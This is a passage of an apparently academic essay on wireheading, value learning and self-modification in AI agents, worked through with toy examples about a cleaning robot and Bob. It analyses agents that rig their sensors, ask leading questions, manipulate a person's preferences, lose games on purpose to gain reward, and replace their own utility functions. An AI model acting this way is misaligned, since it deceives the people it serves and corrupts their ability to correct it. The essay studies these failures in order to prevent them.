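The later post contains a short proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function doesn't choose to build a delusion box. Suppose an action builds a box in some programs and does something useful in others. The proof assumes that the designers have identified all the programs in which the action builds a box and given it no utility there. If the action builds a box with probability 0.3 and gets the dirt into the bin with probability 0.7, its expected utility is 0.7, so the robot prefers to clean, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The proof is correct, but most of the difficulty is in satisfying its assumption.

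Heinisch also describes what happens if the assumption is false. Designers who want their agent to be a hero give high utility to the actions that they expect to save a damsel in distress. They don't foresee that the agent is much more likely to play Super Mario and save the princess in the game than to save a real person.

### The same observations from different worlds

Even a perfect $U$ depends on the agent's beliefs, and some of these can never be tested. Suppose a truck collects Bob's rubbish. In one program, the driver takes it to a dump, and in another he tips it into a river that the robot will never see. If the two programs output the same percepts whatever the robot does, no experiment can distinguish them. If the river program is 2 bits longer, the robot's prior assigns probability 0.8 to the dump and 0.2 to the river, and these probabilities never change, however long the robot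 lives.

The bound on AIXI's prediction errors doesn't help, because it concerns only percepts.

Untestable differences, however, concern only things whose effects never reach the robot's sensors. A program that predicts correctly for every possible action has to keep track of anything the robot could check later. If the robot can lift the carpet, the program has to store whether there is dirt under it, just as an accurate model of the lamp had to store the lamp's state. Programs that make the same predictions about the past but different predictions about an untried action are a different case, because the robot can learn more by trying it.

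Mennen wanted the utility function to cover such unobservable things, and so had doubts when Heinisch rewrote the proposal in terms of probability distributions over percepts. The dump and the river produce the same distribution, so a utility function of the distribution alone must give them the same value. Heinisch thought the two versions were nearly equivalent. They are equivalent for predicting percepts, but Mennen was right that a distribution doesn't determine what happens to the river.

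A reader of Mennen's post raised the more basic objection that the true world might not be among the programs, because it might be at least as hard to compute as the agent itself. The agent would then evaluate $U$ only on approximations of the world that it selected for predicting its observations well. These may not be good approximations of what $U$ is about, since a program could predict the camera's images almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the river.

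### When the model no longer contains the goal

A goal can also stop being well defined when the agent adopts a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontology" for the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate its actions. Designers may define a goal in terms of the states or objects in this ontology. If a new ontology leaves that goal undefined, the agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan.

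For example, a robot's first model might contain a variable for each square of the floor, with the value "clean" or "dirty". Its second model predicts better but contains only molecules. The old utility function $U$ takes the values of the squares as input, so it can't be evaluated on the second model, which has no variables for squares.

One possible repair is to find a map $\varphi$ that translates each state $x$ of the new model into a state of the old one, and to define

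$$U'(x)=U(\varphi(x)).$$

Here $\varphi$ would have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as a dirty square. This is easy for a visible pile of dirt, but every real floor has some dust on it, and the old model didn't define how many grains make a square dirty. Different choices of $\varphi$ can therefore agree on all the ordinary cases and still give the robot different goals.

Hibbard's agent can run into this problem at step $M$, when it first looks for a match, or at any later time, since it may keep improving its model. Hibbard writes that if the agent finds no match, it may fail or keep learning to try to find one. Mennen's agent avoids this problem because its $U$ already has a value for every program. One reader pointed out that this assumes the designers have covered every computable ontology in advance. Before they switch the robot on, they have to decide how to recognize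 dirt among molecules and in any physics that nobody has discovered yet.

### How much misrecognition is too much?

Occasional errors in how the utility function identifies objects need not ruin the robot's behaviour. Hibbard's specifications can include images, so suppose the designers describe a successful cleaning with a series of photographs. Some programs represent the floor only as a long list of coordinates, so the closest match to the photographs may be the picture in the robot's camera. In that case, $U$ would be evaluated on the picture instead of the floor.

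Let $p$ be the share of the agent's belief that consists of such programs. If the robot cleans, it scores 0.8 in all of them, because both the picture and the floor are satisfactory with probability 0.8. If it plays the film, it scores 0.99 in the programs that $U$ misreads and 0 in the others:

$$0.99\cdot p+0\cdot(1-p)=0.99p.$$

The robot therefore plays the film if

$$0.99p>0.8\iff p>\frac{0.8}{0.99}\approx0.81.$$

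So the robot will still clean the floor even if $U$ is wrong about programs to which the agent assigns three quarters of its probability. The list of forbidden actions, by contrast, failed if it omitted a single trick.

The tolerance shrinks when the task is harder. If cleaning succeeded only 30 percent of the time, the film would score higher than cleaning as soon as $p$ exceeded about 0.30. The value of $p$ may also differ from trick to trick. $U$ might give the right value for a screen in front of the camera in nearly every program but the wrong value for a doll's house in most of them. For the agent to clean, cleaning has to score higher than every trick.

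Hibbard grants that his approach requires an accurate model of the environment, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

This is a good answer to the worry about false predictions, but the robot that plays the film need not make any. Its mistake is to match the words "clean floor" to the wrong part of the model. No percept will contradict that match, so more experience won't correct it.

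The 2015 book is more cautious. It says that even a learned model without serious errors is only an approximation, because the agent's history and computing power are limited. A utility function based on the model therefore also only approximates what the designers intended, and the difference can lead to behaviour they didn't want.

### Utility functions that ignore the sensors

The sensors are part of the world too, so a utility function can refer to the world and still reward tampering. In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter work out which utility functions avoid this. They split the state of the world $s$ into the function $d_s$, which stands for any tampering with the reward signal, and the inner state $\check s$, which is everything else. For Bob's robot, $d_s$ can describe what the robot has done to its camera.

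They call a utility function inner-state-based if it depends only on $\check s$. Let $B(s\mid a)$ be the agent's belief that action $a$ leads to state $s$. The expected utility of the action is then

$$V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s).$$

The second step works because $u$ does not depend on $d_s$, so we can add up the probabilities of all states that share the same $\check s$. Two plans that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the camera, so the robot gains nothing from the film.

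The paper's counterexample is the utility function $u(s)=d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'(s)$ is the reward that an honest evaluator sends and $d_s$ represents any tampering with that reward before it reaches the agent. Although $u$ is a function of the state of the world, its value is the reward the agent receives, so an agent with this utility function behaves like a reward maximizer.

A weaker condition is often enough. If tampering can change $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any inner state, it can raise a plan's value by at most $\varepsilon$. The film leaves the floor dirty, so its value is at most $\varepsilon$, and the robot cleans as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.8.

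To find functions with a small $\varepsilon$, Everitt and Hutter suggest applying the same local rule to every small piece of the agent's representation of the world and adding up the results. If a representation has 1,000 pieces, each worth between 0 and 1, and the state of the sensor affects 5 of them, tampering can change the total by at most 5. This approach assumes that neighbouring pieces of the representation correspond to neighbouring places in the world, and that people care about all places about equally. Everitt and Hutter leave it to further research whether these assumptions are plausible. The assumptions fit a goal such as making people happy everywhere better than a goal such as keeping one floor clean.

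Everitt and Hutter present their theorem as a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. In a footnote, they report that Hibbard disagreed in a private communication, saying that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit. They replied that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both.

The footnote doesn't give Hibbard's reasons, but two differences are clear. Under the theorem, the agent is indifferent to its sensors, while Hibbard argues that his agent has a reason to keep them working. The theorem also assumes that the division between the inner state and the sensors is given, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn a model before anyone can look for that division in it.

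## Can the agent learn its utility function from people without manipulating them?

Designers who give an agent a fixed utility function have to finish writing it before they switch the agent on. Bob's robot broke a vase because nobody had included the vase in $U$, and Bob had no way to add it afterwards. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposed an agent that starts out uncertain which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence.

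### Dewey's value learner

The designers of a value learner write down a set of candidate utility functions and a rule $P(U\mid h)$, which gives the probability that the candidate $U$ is the right one after the history $h$. If $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, the agent takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<t}a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ runs over all complete histories that may follow. The first sum averages over possible futures. The second scores each future with every candidate, and weights the scores by the probabilities that the candidates would have at the end of that future.

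Suppose the robot finds a stack of old newspapers on Bob's floor. One candidate utility function gives 1 for throwing them away and 0 for leaving them, and the other gives the reverse. The robot assigns the first a probability of 0.6. If it acts without asking Bob, it throws the papers away, and its expected utility is 0.6. If it asks first, the delay lowers utility by 0.1, but it can then do what Bob wants, so its expected utility is 0.9. It therefore asks, and if Bob says he collects newspapers, it leaves them.

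The formula has to use the later probabilities, because an agent that judged every future by its present probabilities would not ask Bob. It would value throwing the papers away at 0.6 and leaving them at 0.4, whatever Bob said. It would therefore expect only $0.6\cdot0.6+0.4\cdot0.4-0.1=0.42$ from asking, less than the 0.6 it expects from throwing the papers away immediately. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives agents a motive to manipulate the process that selects their values.

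Dewey's formula removes this motive to avoid learning, but it leaves room for another kind of manipulation. The second sum depends only on $h$, so we can give it a name of its own:

$$\bar U(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with utility function $\bar U$. It can raise $\bar U$ by doing well according to the likely candidate utility functions, or by bringing about a history that makes an easily satisfied candidate likely.

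### A leading question

Suppose Bob wants either a clean floor or some peace and quiet. The robot can clean the floor with probability 0.8, or give Bob peace and quiet with certainty by standing still. It scores 0 if it does the wrong one. Bob wants the clean floor with probability 0.9, and the designers' rule is that Bob's answer determines which one he is taken to want.

If the robot asks him neutrally, he answers truthfully. If it asks "You don't want a noisy machine around you now, do you?", he chooses quiet with probability 0.7. The two questions are worth

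$$0.9\cdot0.8+0.1\cdot1=0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\cdot0.8+0.7\cdot1=0.94,$$

so the robot asks the leading question and will probably spend the day standing on a dirty floor.

A better rule would take the question into account. Suppose that Bob always says "quiet" if he wants quiet, and that if he wants a clean floor, he gives in to the leading question two times out of three. He then answers "quiet" with probability 0.7, as before. But that answer now raises the probability that he wants quiet only from 0.1 to $0.1/0.7\approx0.14$, so the robot cleans anyway. The leading question is worth 0.72 and the neutral one is still worth 0.82, so the robot prefers the neutral one.

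Under the better rule, the probability of "Bob wants quiet" after the conversation is 0.1 on average, whichever question the robot asks. The robot can learn what Bob wants but can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction. But to write this rule by hand, the designers would have to know how Bob reacts to every question a clever robot might think of.

### Value reinforcement learning

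*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* tries to get the same protection from the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. The agent then receives the reward $r=d_s(u^*(s))$. The agent doesn't know $u^*$, the utility function of the principal who issues the reward. The self-delusion function $d_s$ again stands for any tampering with the sensor.

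The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, consists of ordinary predictions: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of then receiving the reward $r$, with any tampering taken into account. The second, $C$, concerns the principal. It starts from a prior $C(u)$ over candidate utility functions, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total prior probability of the candidates that assign the value $r$ to state $s$. The agent uses the reward to update $C$, and the value of an action is

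$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Once it has received the reward $r$ in state $s$, only candidates with $u(s)=r$ remain possible. The average of $u(s)$ over these candidates is therefore $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected reward.

In the paper's chess example, the agent can move to a neutral position or lose. Both candidate utility functions give 0 to the neutral position. The true one, $u_1$, gives −1 to losing, and the other, $u_2$, gives 1. The agent initially assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. Its best plan is to lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward is impossible in a lost position under $u_1$, so the agent would become certain of $u_2$. The plan is therefore worth 1 to the agent, compared with 0 for the neutral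 position.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that they call consistency preserving. In every state $s$ to which such an action might lead, and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

After an honest loss, $B$ and $C$ both assign probability 1/3 to a reward of 1. After a loss with the rigged sensor, $B$ assigns that reward probability 1 and $C$ still assigns it 1/3, so the agent may not take that action. To apply the rule, the agent only has to compare two probabilities it can already compute.

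Their main theorem states that, for permitted actions, the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The proof replaces $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$ in the first formula. By Bayes' rule, the agent's later beliefs about $u$, averaged over the rewards it might receive, equal its present beliefs $C(u)$, and the reward drops out. The agent still learns from the reward it actually receives. The paper compares this to checking a fridge for milk, where you should learn whether there is milk from looking inside, not from deciding to look. In the chess example, losing is now worth $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

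(The paper also counts two false sensors as permitted, one that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By its own definition, this is right only for the neutral position, where the true reward is 0 in any case. After a loss, the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.)

The result assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is accurate, that the agent has at least one permitted action, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Most of the designers' work is in making $B$ and $C$ agree. If they know a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate, they can take the agent's reward predictions in those states and solve a system of linear equations for $C(u)$.

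Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of 5 situations with one of 4 sensor conditions. There were 10 candidate utility functions and 7 possible rewards from −3 to 3, and two honest states were enough to recover $C(u)$. A reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The restricted agent chose among its permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an honest sensor. This confirms that the calculation works when the agent can go directly to any state, but the theorem covers only one action and one reward. The paper leaves open what happens in longer interactions, where an agent could prepare its evidence over many steps.

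A candidate utility function that equates utility with the reward received can also cause trouble, because it fits every reward, whether or not the agent has rigged the sensor. The designers therefore need inner-state-based candidates.

Another signal, such as a person's actions or advice, could replace the reward in this scheme, and Everitt and Hutter expect that the restriction can be adapted to such signals. It would rule out the leading question for Bob's robot, because the robot predicts the answer "quiet" with probability 0.7, while its beliefs about what Bob wants give that answer a probability of 0.1.

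### When the evidence is wrong by accident

Sensors also fail without the agent tampering with them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper gives each state a true reward and an observed one. It measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start.

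Without some limit on the errors in the observed rewards, no agent can do well in every world. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't distinguish the two worlds and acts alike in both, so its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step. If it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. So every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum regret any agent could have.

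Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can still do badly when it knows that only a few states are corrupt and uses the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one. This holds even in easy environments where the agent can reach any state and stay there. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, both this agent and a reward maximizer can have an average regret that approaches $1-1/n$, or 0.9 for ten states. The agent prefers whichever observed value best indicates a high true reward, but the state where it observes that value may be corrupt.

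The robot receives feedback about each state only while it is in that state. It learns what the shower is worth only while standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts the false report. Feedback about other states lets the robot compare reports. Suppose there are two states, and the robot receives false reports in at most one of them.

| What the agent observes | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
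|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current state | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states from each | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

If the two full reports agree, they must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. In general, let $q$ be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn all true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe the reward of each state either from a state that is known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the true reports always form a majority. With one corrupt state, three reports on the shower are enough even if one disagrees.

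People could supply such feedback by evaluating situations while the robot is safely back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues also suggest telling the robot stories, since it can hear a story about a shower while it is in the kitchen. They are less optimistic about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function from the actions of a human who knows it. The human's actions mainly provide evidence about states a few steps away. In one constructed example, the agent misperceives the human's action in one of two states, concludes that the human likes that state, and stays there forever.

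Without such feedback, the agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. When at most 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt and high rewards are common, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06. The shower may still be among the states above the threshold, but the agent is no longer certain to choose it.

Comparing reports helps only if the errors differ from place to place, because an agent can't distinguish a world in which every report is true from one in which every report is wrong in the same way. For example, if a robot persuaded Bob to say the same false thing in every room, its evidence would be perfectly consistent.

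### Rigged and uninfluenceable learning

An agent can also bias its learning by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. (Their "reward function" assigns a number to a complete history, so it is a utility function in the sense used here.)

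They call a learning process uninfluenceable if some fact about the world settles the right function and the agent only finds out about that fact. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$ of each function $R$ in each environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the link between environments and utility functions. The agent's actions may change which environments it considers likely, but they don't affect that link.

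A weaker condition is that the agent's choice of policy can't change the probability-weighted average of the utility functions it might learn. A learning process that meets this condition is unriggable, and one that doesn't is riggable. The same child can be in any of these situations, depending on the parents.

| The parents' answers | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
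| They agree, on either career with equal probability | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer with equal probability, independently | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Always banker | Always doctor | Riggable |

In the independent case, the parents may disagree. The right career then depends on which parent the child asks rather than on any fact about the world, although the child can't change the odds of each answer. In the riggable case the child can change those odds, so it is choosing a career rather than learning which one is right.

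A riggable learner may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it is learning about. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's utility by 1, whichever function is right. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. A future banker and a future doctor would both have been better off asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice with certainty, whereas every riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of its functions.

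Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. White winning and black winning are still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

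Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A limited converse also holds, since for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average functions and therefore the same best behaviour. In the child's independent case, the construction needs odd functions such as $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, where $R_B$ is the banker's function and $R_D$ the doctor's. The theorem implies that some uninfluenceable agent would lose on purpose, just as the chess player does, because the facts it learns about are linked to the wrong goals.

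The paper's remedy is to make the agent learn about an event it can't affect. An agent told to maximize whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its goal by forging a message.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of 12 squares. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by whichever parent it asks first, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent adopts the career the mother would name if it followed a fixed default policy of going straight to her, and the experimenters treated that answer as correct.

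| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

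When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer, but its probabilities change only if it hears the answer, so it avoids the conversation.

People disagree about how often agents would behave like this in practice. The forum comment *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* questions the claim quoted in its title, which is about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). According to the comment, an implementation with this problem would be a stretch to write and would look "kind of silly". This is a fair point about designs that treat a person's wishes as a fixed fact, but it is less reassuring about designs that people can correct while they run, because Armstrong and colleagues consider these almost certainly riggable. To avoid rigging, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and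 as a "parent", and value learning was supposed to spare them some of this work.

### Changing what Bob wants

Suppose the designers solve all of these problems. The robot's sensors are accurate, Bob answers every question truthfully, and the utility function refers to Bob himself: it is 1 if the floor is the way Bob wants it at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. The robot can clean the floor, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or spend the day persuading Bob to want the floor left dirty, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Persuasion has the higher expected utility, so the robot chooses it.

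Unlike the leading question, which produced a false answer, this manipulation makes Bob's answer true, because he now likes the dirt. Better inference about his wishes would therefore not lower the score. Demski's "hard problem of wireheading" concerns this kind of manipulation. *Proper value learning through indifference* predicts that even a weaker artificial general intelligence could use social manipulation and leading questions to arrive at the morality it wants.

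The designers could instead base the utility function on what Bob wanted in the morning. Persuading him would then score 0, since the floor would still be dirty by that standard. Hibbard's design includes a utility function of three different histories to address corruption of what he calls the reward generator. Such a function can, for example, take Bob's wishes from one history and the state of the floor from another.

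But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If Bob learns at noon that the floor polish is making his dog ill, a robot that follows his morning wishes will keep polishing. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility depend on the assumption that values are stable. In the bargaining problems they study, agents that refine their preferences do better, both individually and collectively, than simple utility maximizers. Bob would lose that advantage if the robot held him to the values he had that morning.

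The counterfactual version, in which the robot follows what Bob would have wanted if nobody had switched it on, is more flexible because it lets Bob change his mind after a call from the vet. But if the robot reads the warning on the bottle and tells him, his new wish doesn't count, because he wouldn't have had it without the robot. Armstrong and colleagues' definition treats this conversation and the one about the charm of dirt alike, since in both cases the robot's actions would change the goal it is supposed to be learning.

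## What happens if the agent's utility function can be changed?

In the formulas so far, the utility function is a mathematical object that no action can change. But a robot in Bob's house stores its utility function in a memory chip, which is part of the house, just as the vase is.

Heinisch considers cases where an accident damages the memory that stores the utility function, programmers correct a mistake in the function, or the agent rewrites the function to get a higher score. In the last case, the agent is tampering with the evaluator, although the evaluator is now part of the agent.

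### Heinisch's three agents

Heinisch imagines a screen that shows the agent its current utility function, which may change at every step. For any possible future, the agent knows which function it will have at each step, but it still has to decide which of these functions to use to evaluate the future as a whole.

Let $u_i$ be the agent's utility function at step $i$, and let $u_i(h_i)$ be the score it gives to the history up to that step. Let $k$ be the agent's current step and $m$ its final step. We can then write Heinisch's three agents as follows.

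| Agent | What it maximizes | Which function judges a step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_k(h_i)$ | The present one |
| Agent 2 | $\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_i(h_i)$ | The one in force at that step |
| Agent 3 | $\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_m(h_i)$ | The final one |

Agent 1 also plans as if it will go on using its present function, so it prepares for actions that it will never take.

Suppose a program will overwrite the robot's utility function tonight, whatever the robot does, with one that gives every history the maximum score. Agent 1 acts as usual and may fetch polish to use on the floor next week, although from tomorrow it will have no reason to clean. Agent 2 maximizes only today's score, because every later step will get the maximum anyway. Agent 3 scores even today's steps with the function it will have at the end, so all its actions are equally good and it chooses by its tie-breaking rule.

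### The Simpleton Gambit

The robot in this example had no choice about the change. In "Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents", Orseau and Ring gave their agents a choice, which they named the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can have maximal utility at every future step if it agrees to become a "simpleton", which always takes the same default action. LessWrong's reference page *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent may accept because it wrongly believes the offer is genuine. It then gets a very low payoff and can no longer do anything about it.

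In Heinisch's version, the agent accepts by replacing its utility function with one that gives every history the maximum score. Suppose Bob's robot has ten steps left, cleaning earns 0.8 per step, and the maximum is 1. Replacing the function takes no time and doesn't disturb the cleaning at the present step. (I have invented these numbers too.)

| Agent | Keeps its function | Replaces its function | Choice |
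|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 9.8 | Replaces it |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |

Agent 1 sees no difference because it assumes that it will go on cleaning after the replacement. It would actually stop, and its present function would assign 0.8 to the first step and nothing to later steps. Heinisch notes that the agent's choice depends on whether its present function takes into account the memory location where the function is stored.

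Agent 2 gains 0.2 at each of the nine later steps, or 1.8 in total, so it accepts the replacement unless its present function penalizes accepting by at least 1.8. But the present function applies only to the present step, where it can subtract at most 0.8. With more than five steps left, the gain exceeds 0.8, so no penalty can stop the agent. If cleaning earned 0.99 per step, the gain over nine steps would be 0.09, and a small penalty would be enough to stop it. Heinisch compares Agent 2 to people, who sometimes choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially when they have little to lose by doing so.

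Agent 3 accepts whenever it can, because its final utility function determines the utility of the whole future, and accepting lets the agent choose the final function that assigns the highest utility.

Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it tampers with its own evaluator at every opportunity. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to find its flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would also try to end up with large, easily satisfied utility functions. Heinisch herself was "pretty sure" that it would accept the gambit, depending heavily on how many steps were left and how much utility its current function deducted for the change.

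### A change that the agent can foresee

The discussion also produced a small game that shows what is wrong with Agent 1. An agent sends A or B at each of two steps. Between the steps, a program replaces the agent's utility function in a predictable way.

| Messages sent | Present function | Later function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

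Agent 1 first sends A because it expects to send A again and get 10. By the second step it has the later function, which gives 10 for sending B now and −1 for sending A. It sends B, and the result is worth −1 under its original function.

An agent can do better by its present utility function if it predicts how it will act after the change. If it sends A first, it will then send B, and the present function values that outcome at −1. Sending B first is worth 1, because it will then send B again. So it sends B and gets 1. It can't get the 10, because that would require its later self to send something other than B.

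With $U_1$ for the present function and $U_2$ for the later one, the agent first works out its later choice for each possible first message, then picks the first message by its present function:

$$\hat a_2(a_1)=\arg\max_{a_2}U_2(a_1a_2),\qquad a_1=\arg\max_{a_1}U_1\big(a_1\,\hat a_2(a_1)\big).$$

Heinisch didn't think Agent 1 was clever enough for this. AIXI has no way to represent itself as part of its environment, so it can't predict its own later choices. She thought a computable approximation might manage it. After many observations, an environment program that contains a simplified copy of the agent might become one of the simplest programs that fit the history.

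A reader then proposed a general agent, Agent 4, that reasons as in these two equations. Heinisch replied that it was the same as Agent 2. The reader disagreed, because Agent 4 would refuse the Simpleton Gambit. Agent 4 acts so that its present utility function will be satisfied in the future, and a simpleton would not satisfy it.

Part of the disagreement was about notation. Heinisch's functions scored single steps, and the agent added up the scores, while the reader's functions scored whole futures. Once they noticed this, Heinisch conceded she was starting to see the point. She corrected the reader's formula, which had left out some of the future percepts, and concluded that the result was "not really AIXI anymore", though she liked it.

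The two-step game confirms that the reader was right, because Agents 2 and 4 act differently in the same situation and so can't be the same agent. The payoff arrives after the second step, when the later utility function applies, so Agent 2 sends A and then B and counts the result as 10. Agent 4 sends B both times. The reader described Agent 4 as a set of agents, one for each utility function, that play a game against each other.

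Something similar can happen to AIXI even if nobody changes its memory. As another reader noted, an agent with a moving horizon plans up to a certain time step today and up to a later one tomorrow. Tomorrow it will therefore count rewards that it ignores today, and it may abandon today's plan.

### Hibbard's proof

Agent 4 refuses one particular bargain. Hibbard proved in 2012 that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to change its utility function at all.

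In Hibbard's model, a policy $\pi$ looks at the history $h$ and outputs both the next action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use from then on. An agent that keeps its policy chooses $\pi'=\pi$. Replacing the utility function is one way to change the policy, because the new function leads to different actions. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao).$$

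The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ represents the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with the policy $\pi^*$, which always chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value. The same $u$ appears at every step, whatever policy the agent has adopted by then.

The proof assumes that $\gamma$ stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the program for $\pi^*$, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It then runs by contradiction:

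1. Suppose that after some history, a different policy $\pi'$ with some action $a'$ is worth more than $\pi^*$ with any action. Then it is also worth more than $\pi^*$ with that same action $a'$.
2. After $a'$, both policies face the same possible observations with the same probabilities. If $\pi'$ is better on average, it must be better after at least one observation.
3. The history up to that observation has the same utility under both policies. Subtracting this utility and dividing by $\gamma$ shows that the pair $\pi'$ chooses next is worth more than the pair $\pi^*$ chooses next.
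4. But $\pi^*$ always chooses the most valuable pair, so this is impossible.

The environment must not be able to read the agent's program, because otherwise the agent could gain by changing it. Suppose Bob inspects the robot's code every morning and locks the robot out unless the code contains a rule about vases. A robot without the rule gets no utility, so it gains by adding the rule, even when judged by a utility function that ignores vases.

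The result doesn't prevent the agent from learning. As Hibbard explains, an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, and the definition of the agent already includes this. It judges a new utility function by looking forward, using its current function. Hibbard also warns that the proof guarantees nothing about a physical machine, which may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

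### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter found a weakness in the assumption about strict improvement. An agent that doesn't know what self-modification would do to it sees no improvement in modifying itself, so under Hibbard's rule it also doesn't do so. Hibbard's result holds for this agent too, but only because the rule breaks ties against self-modification.

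Their own example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that makes the agent's utility function return 1 for every history. In their model, each action combines an ordinary move with a choice of the utility function (or policy) for the next step. They compare three ways of calculating the value of a plan at step $t$.

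| Agent | Function that scores step $k$ | Policy that the agent expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $u_{k+1}$, which it selects during that step | Present or future | Wants it |
| Ignorant | $u_t$, the present one | Present | Indifferent |
| Realistic | $u_t$, the present one | Future | Avoids harmful changes |

There is a theorem about each. For a hedonistic agent, an optimal plan is to choose the function that always returns 1. The plan's value is

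$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

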